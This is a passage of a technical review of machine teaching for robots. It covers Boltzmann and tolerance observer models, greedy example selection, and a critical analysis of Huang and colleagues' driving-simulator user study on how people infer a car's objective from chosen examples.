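The difference comes from how much worse the robot's path scores than the alternative under each wrong objective. With a mud cost of 1.5, the path scores half a point worse in A but 2 points worse when the robot makes the five-action detour. With a mud cost of 4.5, it scores half a point worse in B and 2 points worse when the robot crosses two squares. More mud widens these gaps. If the robot takes eight extra actions to avoid three mud squares in one example and crosses three to save ten actions in another, the soft observer's belief in the true cost reaches 0.94.

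A robot that plans for a soft observer therefore favors examples in which the wrong objectives fit its behavior much worse than the true one does. An exact observer rules out a wrong objective whether it falls short by a thousandth of a point or by ten. Wide margins also help an observer who tolerates small differences. With $\tau = 1$, this observer still considers costs of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 possible after seeing A and B, but only the true cost after seeing the two examples with two mud squares.

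The soft model does not account for how clear the choice is under the true objective. The robot with a mud cost of 3 saves 1 point by taking the five-action detour, the same saving as in A. A person who finds one of these choices a close call might find the other just as close.

Both updates also help an observer recover from a mistake. The exact observer who miscounted the detour in A as four actions had no candidates left after B. A soft observer who makes the same mistake assigns a probability of 0.50 to 4.5 and 0.30 to the true cost. If the robot shows A and B two more times and the observer reads them correctly, the true cost becomes the most probable, at 0.59.

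### The same formula as maximum entropy

Inverse reinforcement learning already had a formula of this kind, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from more than 100,000 miles of location records. Drivers make imperfect choices, so there may be no sensible objective that makes all their routes optimal. Ziebart and colleagues instead looked for a probability distribution over routes that reproduces the drivers' average feature totals. Many distributions do, and they took the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no further preferences of its own. For a set of possible paths $\Xi_E$, it has the form

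$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\xi)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\xi' \in \Xi_E} e^{R_\theta(\xi')}.$$

Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The sum $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

To get from here to the soft likelihood, multiply all rewards by $\lambda$, then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of the best path's reward, $e^{\lambda R_\theta(\xi_E^{\theta})}$:

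$$\frac{e^{\lambda R_\theta(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\lambda R_\theta(\xi')}} = \frac{e^{-\lambda\, d_{\text{reward}}(\xi_E^{\theta},\, \xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{-\lambda\, d_{\text{reward}}(\xi_E^{\theta},\, \xi')}}.$$

The right-hand side is the normalized soft likelihood with distance measured in lost reward. The formula is the same as in Ziebart's taxi problem, where the analyst allows for drivers who sometimes take a worse route. Here the robot always takes the best path, and the noise is in the observer's judgment of whether it did. So $\lambda$ describes how finely the observer can judge, while in the taxi problem it would describe how reliably drivers choose.

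The formula assigns probabilities to whole paths, while other models, including the one Baker and colleagues used for their maze experiments, assign them one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues show that the two approaches can disagree even when every path is equally good. In their example, two of three equally rewarding routes begin with the same road. The whole-path model gives each route a probability of one third, while the action-by-action model gives one half to the route with its own first road and one quarter to each of the others. In their test on 7,403 held-out taxi trips, the whole-path model's predicted route matched at least 90 percent of the driver's route in 53 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for the action-by-action model. Huang prefers whole paths because an observer model shouldn't favor an example just for having fewer turnings for the robot to choose from.

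### Leaving out the normalizing constant

Huang and colleagues found that normalizing by the sum over all possible paths made very little difference to their results, so they used the raw value $e^{-\lambda d}$. Strictly speaking, their observer is therefore not the maximum-entropy one. The raw value equals the maximum-entropy probability of the robot's path divided by that of the best path, so it is 1 whenever the robot's path is optimal, no matter how many other paths are almost as good.

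Suppose the delivery robot has two paths in each situation, through the mud or around it. After seeing A alone, the observer without normalization assigns probability 0.26 to each of the mud costs 3, 4.5 and 6, because the detour is best under all of them. The observer who normalizes assigns 0.31 to a cost of 6 and only 0.23 to the true cost of 3. If mud costs 6, crossing it would be a serious mistake, so even a careless robot would almost certainly go around. If mud costs 3, the detour is only 1 point better, so a careless robot might well have crossed.

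Normalizing lowers the belief in the true cost from 0.39 to 0.35 after both A and B, and from 0.77 to 0.67 after the two examples with two mud squares. The wide-margin examples are still much better than A and B, which fits what Huang and colleagues saw in their driving task.

Normalizing also makes the number of alternatives matter. Suppose example B takes place in an open hall with three equally long detours instead of one, and the robot still crosses the mud. An observer who normalizes and sees only this example now gives 0.38 to the lowest mud cost instead of 0.31, and 0.20 to the true cost instead of 0.23. The observer treats the crossing as stronger evidence of a low mud cost because the robot passed up three detours rather than one. But the detours are practically the same, and it is hard to see why a person would draw a stronger conclusion from three of them than from one.

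Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) made this criticism in *LESS is More*, a paper on modeling how people choose paths. The Boltzmann model comes from theories of choice among separate options, such as different products. Paths through space form a continuum, and some regions contain many more nearly identical paths than others. If the paths left and right around an obstacle are equally good, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two paths similar to the one on the right lowers the model's probability of going left to 0.25.

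Their alternative divides each path's weight by a measure of how many other paths resemble it:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto \frac{e^{R_\theta(\xi)}}{\int s\big(\phi(\xi), \phi(\bar\xi)\big)\, d\bar\xi}.$$

The similarity $s$ is highest for two paths with the same feature totals and falls as the totals diverge. If the three detours in the hall have identical totals and differ clearly from the crossing, together they get the weight of a single detour, and the observer draws the same conclusion as if there were only one.

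Bobu and colleagues tested both models online with 77 people, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 percent went left. Another group of 37 people had one good path on the left and three on the right, and 41 percent of them went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23 percent, which the data contradict. The similarity model predicted 47.5 percent, and in a group this small the difference from 41 percent could be chance. Neither model predicted that people would prefer one of the three paths on the right over the other two.

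A Boltzmann learner therefore concludes too little from a path with many near-copies and too much from a path with few. Bobu and colleagues showed this in simulation, where each model inferred objectives best from choices that the same model had generated. They also collected demonstrations from 12 people who moved a robot arm by hand. The learner can't list every path an arm could take, so it has to estimate the normalizing sum from a sample of paths. In a task where people had to keep a coffee mug away from a laptop, conclusions from a single demonstration varied less between samples with the similarity model than with the Boltzmann model, as long as the samples held no more than 100 paths. When the learner pooled all 12 demonstrations, its conclusions varied less with the Boltzmann model.

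This evidence concerns the paths people choose for themselves. The experiment didn't test whether people who watch a robot also treat similar paths as one option. Leaving out normalization is another way to avoid the problem, because an observer who uses raw values looks only at the best path under each objective and never counts the alternatives. However, such an observer can't distinguish a path that was clearly the best from one that was only slightly better than the others.

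### Building the list one example at a time

With an observer model in hand, the robot can calculate how any list of examples would change the observer's belief. Checking every list is out of the question, because the situations in the driving simulator make about 225 million pairs and vastly more lists of ten. Huang and colleagues therefore add one example at a time:

1. Draw a set of candidate objectives, 1,000 in the driving task, and give each the same starting probability.
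2. For every situation, find the robot's best path and calculate the observer's belief in the true objective if the robot showed that path next.
3. Add the situation that gives the highest belief, and update the belief in every candidate.
4. Repeat until no further example would raise the belief in the true objective, or until the list has ten examples.

If $b(\theta)$ is the observer's current belief, step 3 picks

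$$\arg\max_{E} \frac{P(\xi_E^{\theta^*} \mid \theta^*)\, b(\theta^*)}{\sum_{\theta} P(\xi_E^{\theta^*} \mid \theta)\, b(\theta)}.$$

According to Huang, this took less than a minute for each model, because the program had already computed the best path for every situation under every candidate.

For the tolerance update with equal starting probabilities, this greedy method is provably near-optimal. Each example eliminates the same candidates whether it comes first or last, so adding it later never eliminates more new candidates than adding it earlier. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. If the function also never decreases, the greedy method has the 63 percent guarantee for a fixed number of picks.

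Huang states the argument in terms of the number of eliminated candidates, which has diminishing returns, but the observer's belief in the true objective can grow by more with each example. If there are three equally likely candidates and each example eliminates a wrong one, the first example raises that belief from a third to a half, and the second raises it from a half to certainty. The two measures still pick the same next example, because with equal probabilities the belief is highest when the fewest candidates remain. But the 63 percent guarantee doesn't carry over to the belief. If the best list eliminates all 999 wrong candidates, a greedy list of the same length is guaranteed only to eliminate at least 632. An observer with 368 candidates left would give the true one a probability of about 0.3 percent. The set cover guarantee is more reassuring here, because it means the greedy method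 needs at most about seven times as many examples as the best list to eliminate all 999.

Huang and colleagues claim no such guarantee for the soft update. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) had found one for a related learner in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, which aimed to teach online workers to sort images, for example into butterflies and moths. Their learner keeps a rule until an example contradicts it, then switches at random to another, and is less likely to pick one that clearly failed on earlier examples. Singla and colleagues could not prove diminishing returns for the learner's actual error. They instead used the total weight the wrong rules have lost, multiplying each rule's loss by its error rate and leaving out the denominator of Bayes' rule when computing the weights. This quantity has diminishing returns. Choosing examples greedily to maximize it brings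 the learner's expected error below any chosen target, using at most a logarithmic factor more examples than the minimum for a stricter target.

The same reasoning covers the soft observer of a robot, as long as the likelihoods are the raw values $e^{-\lambda d}$. The true objective then always keeps its full weight. Let $W$ be the total weight that the wrong objectives still have. The belief in the true objective is

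$$P(\theta^* \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) = \frac{P(\theta^*)}{P(\theta^*) + W},$$

so the example that lowers $W$ the most also raises the belief the most. Each example multiplies a wrong objective's weight by a fixed factor between zero and one, and a fixed factor takes less away when less remains. In the delivery task, the first showing of A lowers the weight of the mud cost 1.5 from 0.20 to 0.12, and a second showing lowers it to 0.07. The weight removed therefore has diminishing returns, and the greedy method comes with the same 63 percent guarantee for that quantity. The proof fails if the observer normalizes over paths, because an example can then lower the weight of the true objective as well.

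The stopping rule works differently for the two updates. A tolerant observer gains nothing from a repeated example, so the robot stops once no situation would eliminate another candidate. The soft observer gains a little from almost any informative example, even a repeated one, so the robot would usually continue to the limit of ten, unless the belief is already so close to 1 that the computed gain rounds to zero.

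### Choosing the threshold and the rate

The list depends heavily on the threshold $\tau$ and the rate $\lambda$. In the delivery task, A and B together raise a soft observer's belief in the true cost from 0.20 to 0.22 if $\lambda$ is 0.1, to 0.39 if it is 1, and to 0.99 if it is 10. If $\tau$ is too large or $\lambda$ is too small, nearly every example is uninformative. With a very small $\tau$ or a very large $\lambda$, one or two examples are enough and the robot stops.

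Huang and colleagues had no measurements of how finely people judge a car's path, so they assumed that people can learn from examples but are imprecise. The first assumption rules out a very large threshold. The second rules out a very small one and implies that people should benefit from seeing several examples. For each model, they tried eleven values from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$, each ten times the one before. They kept only the values for which the complete list gave a belief at least 0.1 higher than the first example alone, then chose the one that produced the largest number of different examples.

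This is a reasonable way to start without data, but it presupposes how many examples people need. The lists for approximate observers are longer than the single example for the exact observer partly because the procedure selects settings that produce long lists. A factor of ten between neighboring values is also coarse, given how much the belief in the delivery task changes with each step. The procedure doesn't ensure that the chosen value suits a particular person, and a robot that plans with the wrong value may pick poor examples.

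### Bayesian selection since 2025

Moumita Choudhury, Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein object to a different part of this method, its fixed list of candidates. Their short paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), is about policy summarization, which means describing an agent's behavior through selected demonstrations. They point out that existing Bayesian methods, including that of Huang and colleagues, require the true objective to be on the list, and that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the list's length.

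They let the reward take any value instead. An algorithm called ValueWalk estimates the observer's belief by drawing sample rewards that are plausible given the demonstrations so far. The observer model is a soft one that assigns probabilities one action at a time, as in the maze experiments. The agent then plans a demonstration in which each action $a$ in state $s$ earns the score

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, R^*)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a \mid s, \tilde R_i)},$$

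where $R^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde R_1, \dots, \tilde R_N$ are the samples. An action scores highly if it is likely under the true reward and unlikely under the rewards that the observer still finds plausible.

By Bayes' rule, this score is the factor by which the action multiplies the observer's belief in the true reward. In the earlier example of the hasty and cautious cars, merging ahead scores 0.9/0.55, or about 1.64, which raises the belief from 50 to 82 percent. For a single action, then, the method agrees with the greedy rule of Huang and colleagues. The two differ over a longer demonstration because the planner adds the scores of successive actions, giving later ones less weight, while Bayes' rule would multiply them, so the demonstration with the highest total may not raise the belief the most.

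Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein illustrate the method on a small grid with three goals of different value. They report that the demonstrations it selects help a simulated observer infer the true rewards more accurately and behave better. They had not yet compared the method with other machine teaching methods or tested it with people.

In related work on the opposite problem, a machine learns from a person and chooses what to ask. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select the scenarios in which a human demonstration should be most informative, and test this on grid tasks. Their learner doesn't know the objective, so it has to consider all the demonstrations the person might give. A robot teacher already knows what it will do in each situation, so it can calculate the effect on its model observer directly.

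*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* uses a partly soft update to choose demonstrations for people. The update treats all weights consistent with an example equally. For inconsistent weights, probability falls exponentially with distance from the boundary between the two groups. The raw soft likelihood is also flat for objectives that fit the example and falls for those that don't, but the fall depends on lost reward instead of distance. A four-action detour around two mud squares sets the same boundary as a two-action detour around one, so an observer who measures distance from the boundary learns the same from either. An observer who measures lost reward learns more from the longer detour, because it loses twice as many points under every objective that doesn't fit. For its user study, the thesis used the partly soft update to prepare one sequence of demonstrations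 for everyone. The demonstrations became gradually harder and addressed misconceptions that learners were likely to share.

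## Testing the example sets on people: the driving experiment

Examples that let a modeled observer infer the car's objective may still teach a person very little. Huang and colleagues therefore showed groups of people the lists of examples they had computed for the exact observer and the five approximate ones, then tested how well each group could predict the car's behavior. They later added groups who saw random examples or at least one example of every strategy.

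### The simulated highway

The simulator has a three-lane highway with one other car. The self-driving car starts in the middle lane, always at the same speed, and has to either move into the right lane or keep driving forward. The other car can start in any lane, at one of 16 distances and one of 13 speeds, and it either holds its speed or changes it in one of 16 ways. These options make up 21,216 situations, and Huang gives the number in each of the four types.

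| Type | Number of situations | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Merging (the other car is in the right lane, where the self-driving car has to go) | 3,536 | Merge ahead of it, or merge behind it |
| Braking (the other car is in front, in the same lane) | 1,768 | Stay behind it, or change lanes to pass |
| Tailgating (the other car is behind, in the same lane) | 1,768 | Change lanes, or speed up |
| Other (the other car is not in the way) | 14,144 | Move into the right lane, or drive on |

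In two thirds of the situations, then, the car can reach its goal without responding to the other car at all.

The car's objective puts a weight of −64 on closeness to the other car, −1 on departure from the initial speed, −0.5 on distance from the goal, and −0.1 each on acceleration and turning. Huang and colleagues rescaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1 but left closeness on its own scale, so its weight is not directly comparable to theirs. They describe the car as not overly cautious about staying away from others. Every group in the experiment had to learn this objective.

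### The prediction test

Huang and colleagues gave participants a multiple-choice test, because people can't easily write down a set of weights or drive the way someone else would. Participants first watched videos of the examples one at a time, in the order the algorithm had picked them. They then saw six new situations, one for each strategy in the merging, braking and tailgating types. Each situation came with four possible paths, two for each strategy, and only one was the path the car would really take. In a merging situation, for example, two paths led ahead of the other car and two led behind it. Participants picked the path they thought best matched the car's driving style, and rated from 1 to 7 how closely each path matched it. To keep the four paths from looking too similar, the researchers used only wrong paths that scored well below the right one under the car's objective.

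They combined each choice with the participant's confidence $c$ in it to get a confidence score:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} +c & \text{if the chosen path is correct,}\\ -c & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

A confident answer scores 7 if it is correct and −7 if it is wrong, because a person who is wrong about the car is better off being unsure. Someone who guesses at random and always reports a confidence of 4 will average −2, since three guesses in four are wrong. Huang's chart of the group results runs only from −2.5 to 1.5, so no group came close to mastering the car's behavior.

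The score depends on both accuracy and confidence. Suppose two groups both pick the right path 40 percent of the time. If one group always reports a confidence of 6 and the other always reports 2, the first averages −1.2 and the second −0.4. When people are wrong more often than right, a list that only makes them less sure will raise their score. Huang and colleagues report similar results from accuracy alone when comparing the approximate models with one another, so differences in confidence probably do not explain that ranking.

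### Approximate models against the exact one

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw only one of the six lists, because what they learned about the car from one list would have carried over to the next. At the end, participants had to name the two goals the car could have. The researchers excluded the 30 who got this wrong as inattentive, which left 161 people, or about 27 per list.

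Huang and colleagues hypothesized that allowing for approximate inference would raise people's scores, but they did not predict which approximate model would work best. For most of the approximate observers, including the one using the soft likelihood with lost reward, people who saw the longer lists of examples did not score much better than people who saw the single example chosen for the exact observer.

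The group that saw the list for the tolerance update with physical distance scored highest, and significantly better than the group that saw the list for the exact observer (p = 0.025). If the two lists were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 40 experiments.

Huang and colleagues also compared the approximate models with one another. The choice of distance had what they call a marginal effect (F(2,163) = 2.69, p = .07), with physical distance doing best and lost reward worst. The type of update had no detectable effect, though groups taught with the soft update scored very slightly lower on average, mostly when the distance was physical.

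They suggest that people keep an objective in mind when its best path looks like the one they saw, whether or not the two paths earn similar rewards. Physical distance may do better than strategy because people notice differences within a strategy, such as how much room the car leaves when it merges behind another. The tolerance update may do slightly better because remembering which objectives are still possible is easier than tracking a probability for each. The experiment did not test any of these explanations. Lost reward may also have done badly because the researchers had to guess the threshold and the rate, and a poor guess can produce a poor list even if the distance is right.

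There is no sign that the winning list did better just because it was longer than the exact observer's. The number of examples did not predict how well people did (r = 0.03), though this check is weak because it compares only a handful of lists that also differed in every other way.

The significant result is less convincing than its p-value makes it look, because Huang and colleagues chose the winning model after seeing the scores. With five approximate models, there were five chances for one to beat the exact model by luck. The usual correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.125, well above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. That correction is somewhat strict here, because all five comparisons use the same exact-model group and so aren't independent. There was also some reason to expect physical distance to do well, because lists chosen with it had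 taught a wide range of modeled observers in the earlier simulations. But picking the best of five also tends to exaggerate its advantage, because the winner probably had good luck as well as a good list. Huang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison by showing the same two lists to new people, which would have shown whether the advantage was real.

The numbers reported for the effect of distance are also puzzling. The second figure in brackets after F is 163, but it should be smaller than the number of people in the analysis. Only 161 people remained after the exclusions, and this analysis covered only the approximate models. The figure may be too high because the analysis counted the strategy group twice, once under each type of update, which would overstate the amount of data.

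### Against randomly chosen examples

Beating the exact model does not prove that choosing examples is worthwhile, since a passenger could simply watch the car in whatever situations come up. To represent that alternative, Huang and colleagues recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them the car's behavior in eight randomly drawn situations. Because many situations are uninformative, they gave random selection a fair chance by using eight examples, the most that any other group had seen.

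In a list of eight random situations, fewer than three on average involve an interaction with the other car. Only about one in six random lists contains at least one merging, one braking and one tailgating situation, and even fewer show both strategies for each.

A single random list can also be unusually good or bad. Huang and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 lists, ranked them by how strongly the exact observer would believe in the true objective after seeing each one, and used the middle list. Using a middle list is sensible, but the exact observer was a poor choice for ranking them, because in the simulations it had learned the objective perfectly from every list. If most of the 1,000 lists also left it certain, they would tie, and the middle list would be little different from an arbitrary draw. One of the approximate observers would have distinguished the lists better, because they all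 learned poorly from the random list.

People who saw the best model's list scored higher than people who saw the random list, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). People appeared to learn less from the exact observer's single example than from the random list. The advantage of the chosen lists was less clear for people than in simulation, where the approximate observers learned far more from the lists chosen for them than from the random list.

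### Seeing one strategy without its opposite

Huang and colleagues looked at the individual answers and found that people did well on a strategy if they had already seen an example of it. People who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than people who had seen neither, apparently because they expected the car to repeat the strategy they had seen.

Because of the test's format, someone who makes this mistake can score worse than someone who has seen no merging at all. If the car merges behind in a test situation, a person convinced that it always merges ahead will choose one of the two paths that lead ahead and be wrong. With a confidence of 5, they score −5. Someone who has seen no merging will pick the right path a quarter of the time, and with a confidence of 3 they will average −1.5.

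To measure the pattern, Huang and colleagues counted the helpful examples for each strategy. Let $n_A$ be the number of examples of strategy $A$ in a list, and $n_B$ the number of examples of its opposite. Then

$$\text{helpful}(A) = \begin{cases} n_A & \text{if } n_A > 0,\\ -n_B & \text{if } n_A = 0.\end{cases}$$

A list with two examples of merging ahead and none of merging behind has a helpful-example count of 2 for merging ahead and −2 for merging behind. A list with one of each has a count of 1 for both. The helpful-example count correlated strongly with people's confidence scores (r = 0.83, p = 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹).

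The correlation is not as strong as it looks. Its p-value fits 42 data points, presumably the average scores of seven groups on six test situations. Averaging removes the differences between individuals, so the number of helpful examples would predict one person's answers much less well. The 42 points are also not independent, because each group's six averages depend on the same list and the same people. And the researchers defined helpful examples after noticing the pattern, in a way that already treats seeing only the opposite strategy as worse than seeing neither. Even so, the pattern is strong enough to deserve attention, and it fits the intuition that people expect a robot to repeat what it has done before.

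It is also hard to reconcile with the observer models, in which people can predict a strategy without seeing an example of it. In the journal version of the paper, Huang and colleagues concluded that their candidate models do not fully capture how people extrapolate from examples. Huang suggests that people may learn a rule for what the car does in each type of situation without inferring an objective. Alternatively, they may reason in two stages, first deciding which strategy the car will follow and then using its objective to predict its path within that strategy. They would need an example of each strategy for the first stage.

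People don't always rely on copying, though. In the grid tasks of *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, 25 participants had to explain their predictions in writing. Fifteen mostly wrote about the penalties for different features and the trade-offs between them, and only two mostly referred to what the robot had done before. Having to explain their predictions may have encouraged people to look for reasons, and trade-offs are easier to spot in a grid with a few marked squares than in a video of a car.

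The coverage finding could also explain why the winning model succeeded. The lists chosen for different observers contained different strategies, so people may have learned more from the winning list because of the strategies it happened to include, even if the tolerance update with physical distance describes their reasoning poorly.

### Adding coverage to the selection

Huang and colleagues then changed the selection algorithm so that its lists would include every strategy. Their earlier workshop abstract had already proposed a hybrid of this kind. The new algorithm looks for the list of situations that maximizes

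$$P\left(\theta^* \mid \xi_{E_1}^{\theta^*},\dots,\xi_{E_n}^{\theta^*}\right) + \nu \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{at least one example follows strategy } c\right].$$

The first term is the observer's belief in the true objective, as before. The second counts how many of the eight strategies appear in the list, and $\nu$ sets how much that count matters.

The algorithm still adds one example at a time. At first $\nu$ is 0, and it picks the example that raises the belief the most. Once no example would raise the belief by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, $\nu$ becomes 1. Each missing strategy is then worth a full point, far more than any remaining gain in belief, so the algorithm adds an example of a strategy it has not yet shown. If several examples qualify, such as several of merging behind, it picks the one that leaves the observer model's belief highest.

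This order gives priority to the weights and uses coverage to fill the gaps. It also requires someone to define the strategies. Huang and colleagues did this by hand for their highway, and Huang suggests that a program could do it by grouping similar paths.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers recruited 63 more people, kept 53, and split them into two groups. One group saw a list chosen with coverage and the best observer model. The other saw one random situation for each of the eight strategies, which provides coverage without an observer model. The researchers compared both groups with the people who had already seen the best model's list or the random list without coverage.

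People who saw the list that combined coverage with the best model scored highest of the four groups, and significantly higher than people who saw the random list (p = 0.049). People who saw random examples with coverage did not score significantly higher than the random-list group (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues conclude that coverage and the observer model are both useful. They acknowledge that they did not correct the significant result for the number of comparisons. They had now compared three groups with the random one, and the same correction as before would raise 0.049 to about 0.15.

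They also tested the effect of coverage across all four groups and reported a marginal benefit, F(1,107) = 1.82, p = .07. But an F of 1.82 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .18, which most researchers would not call marginal. A t-statistic of 1.82 does give .07, so they may have written F where they meant t. Huang's thesis repeats the same numbers, so it does not settle this. If the F is right, the overall test provides very little evidence that coverage helps.

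### How large the differences were

The table shows approximately how much better one list was than another, calculated from the p-values, which do not measure this directly. The calculation assumes two-sided tests and about 27 people in each group. Each difference is given in standard deviations, the typical spread of scores among people who saw the same list, with a 95 percent confidence interval.

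| Comparison | p-value | Implied difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model against exact model | 0.025 | 0.63 | 0.08 to 1.17 |
| Best model against random | 0.23 | 0.33 | −0.22 to 0.88 |
| Best model with coverage against random | 0.049 | 0.55 | 0.00 to 1.09 |
| Random with coverage against random | 0.159 | 0.39 | −0.16 to 0.93 |

All four intervals are wide. With 27 people per group, a difference must be at least about 0.76 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and all the differences in the table are smaller. The best model's list may well be better than random examples by a useful margin, but this experiment was too small to confirm it. Reliably detecting a real advantage of a third of a standard deviation would take about 145 people per group.

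The effect sizes also weaken the argument that the observer model adds something to coverage. Huang and colleagues made this argument because one group with coverage did significantly better than the random group and the other did not. But the two groups with coverage differ by only about 0.16 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a difference this small would take roughly 600 people per group. The claim that coverage improves the best model's list has the same problem, because the implied gain is about 0.2 standard deviations.

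Random examples with coverage did almost as well as the most elaborate method, and they don't require a model of the observer. To use them today, a designer only has to list the strategies and show one example of each.

### One list per model

Statistical tests of this kind treat the participants as a sample from a larger population, so they indicate whether other people would respond to the same lists in the same way, but not whether another list chosen for the same observer would work as well. Each observer model was represented by a single list, which also depended on the guessed threshold or rate. The exact model is the extreme case because its list had only one example. Other situations in the simulator may also rule out every wrong objective, and people might have learned much more or much less from one of those.

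The random group and the two coverage groups also joined after the first experiment, so Huang and colleagues could not randomly assign people between them and the original groups. The later participants were slightly younger on average, at about 33 and 34 compared with 37. This difference probably matters little, but the pool of online workers could also have changed in ways nobody measured.

The experiment also tested only one car with one objective. A car that keeps well away from others might show different strategies and be easier or harder to predict. The videos may not have conveyed some of what a passenger would feel, and Huang suspects that participants overlooked the car's acceleration. Because driving is familiar, participants also had expectations about how cars behave that they would not have about a warehouse robot.

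### Later experiments

No one appears to have replicated this experiment. There also seems to be no later study comparing how well two groups predict the robot when one is taught with examples chosen for an exact observer and the other with examples chosen for an approximate one.

The study most similar to the driving experiment is the user study in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which had 212 participants after exclusions and used three grid tasks. It tested two methods for selecting examples. The older method judges examples by single departures from the robot's policy, as the set cover method does. The newer method compares the robot's path with the paths a learner would expect, given what they have probably concluded so far, and favors examples that contradict those expectations. Both methods assume the learner infers the objective exactly,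 and they differ only in the alternatives they assume the learner has in mind.

Overall, people learned equally well from both methods (p = .49). This study had over 100 people per method, so it could have detected a smaller difference than the driving experiment could. People taught with the newer method, which uses a more realistic observer model, did worse on the easy tests, finding the best path in 83 percent of them compared with 90 percent for the older method. They did better on the hard tests, with 44 percent compared with 37 percent. They also reported more mental effort. The researchers suspect that the first few examples were too far from what people expected.

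Lee and colleagues later tested a teaching method that keeps a partly soft model of the learner's beliefs. Among 204 participants, those taught with the full method lost 43 percent less reward in their test answers than those who only watched a fixed list of examples. But the full method also tested people during the lesson, corrected their mistakes, and gave them extra examples and tests on whatever they had misunderstood. The benefit could have come from any of these, so the study does not show whether an approximate observer model leads to better examples than an exact one.

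## Allowing for features the observer overlooks

The observer models so far assume that a person knows which features the robot's objective includes, but some people may not. Suppose a car stays well behind another to avoid having to brake hard. A passenger who doesn't consider braking may explain the distance by overestimating how heavily the car's objective penalizes closeness.

### An observer who weighs only some features

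Let $S$ be the set of features that the observer takes into account. The observer scores a path by

$$R_{\theta,S}(\xi) = \sum_{j \in S} \theta_j\,\phi_j(\xi)$$

and expects the robot to take the path $\xi_E^{\theta,S}$ with the highest score. They compare this path with the robot's actual path using the exact, tolerance or soft update, which gives a likelihood $P(\xi \mid \theta, S)$. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into the belief $P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n, S)$.

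The robot still chooses its path using all the features, so its true objective is not among the observer's candidates, and no list of examples can lead the observer to it. The robot can teach at most the correct trade-off among the features in $S$.

A robot that doesn't know $S$ can give each possible subset a probability $P(S)$ and average the beliefs that the observer would reach:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) = \sum_{S} P(S)\,P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n, S).$$

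The driving task has five features, so the sum has 31 terms, one for each non-empty subset. With 20 features it would have more than a million, and a designer would have to limit the sum to the oversights that seem likely. Showing more examples doesn't change $P(S)$, because the robot's behavior gives no information about what the observer notices.

### Two detours to a recharge station

The delivery robot in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also earns 3.5 points for recharging its battery at a station. It still loses 1 point for each action and 3 for entering mud. Suppose the robot works in the building with irregular corridors, where a detour can add an odd number of actions, and an observer considers the same five mud penalties as before but ignores the station.

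In one example with no mud, the robot takes three extra actions to reach the station and gains half a point overall. The observer sees these actions as wasted, and no penalty for mud can explain them, because the detour loses 3 points under all five candidates. The exact observer therefore rejects every candidate. The soft observer, with $\lambda = 1$, multiplies every candidate's weight by the same factor, 0.05. After rescaling, each weight is again one fifth, so the observer has learned nothing.

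An exact observer who is also unsure of the penalty for an action can draw an even worse conclusion. The detour implies that actions carry no penalty or even earn points. Examples A and B from the earlier sections imply that actions carry no penalty or lose points. The only objective that satisfies all three examples gives zero weight to both mud and actions, so it describes a robot with no preferences.

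In another example, the direct route crosses one mud square. The robot takes five extra actions that avoid the mud and take it past the station. These actions lose it 5 points, but avoiding the mud saves 3 and passing the station earns 3.5. An observer who ignores the station thinks the robot gave up 5 points just to avoid the mud, and concludes that the penalty for mud is at least 5.

| Candidate mud cost | Regret if the station is ignored | Exact observer, ignoring the station | Soft observer, ignoring the station | Soft observer, counting the station |
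|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 3 (true) | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

The exact observer is now certain that mud costs 6, twice the true amount. With a tolerance of 1 point, it would still rule out the true cost and keep 4.5 and 6. The soft observer still considers the true cost possible but recovers slowly. If the robot then shows A and B once each, this observer gives 4.5 a probability of 0.56 and the true cost only 0.21. Without the station example, the true cost would have reached 0.39. Even after the robot shows A and B three times each, the true cost is only as probable as 4.5.

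This mistake is harder to detect than the one in the example without mud. An observer who attributes the detour to mud has no reason to suspect that they have missed something, whereas they would if they couldn't explain the detour at all.

The robot can use the sum over subsets to decide when the risk is worth taking. After the five-action detour, a soft observer who counts the station and knows its value raises their belief in the true mud cost from 0.20 to 0.23, while one who ignores the station lowers that belief to 0.08. If the robot thinks there is more than about a 19 percent chance that the person ignores the station, it should expect the example to lower the person's belief in the true cost on average.

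### Simulated drivers with a missing feature

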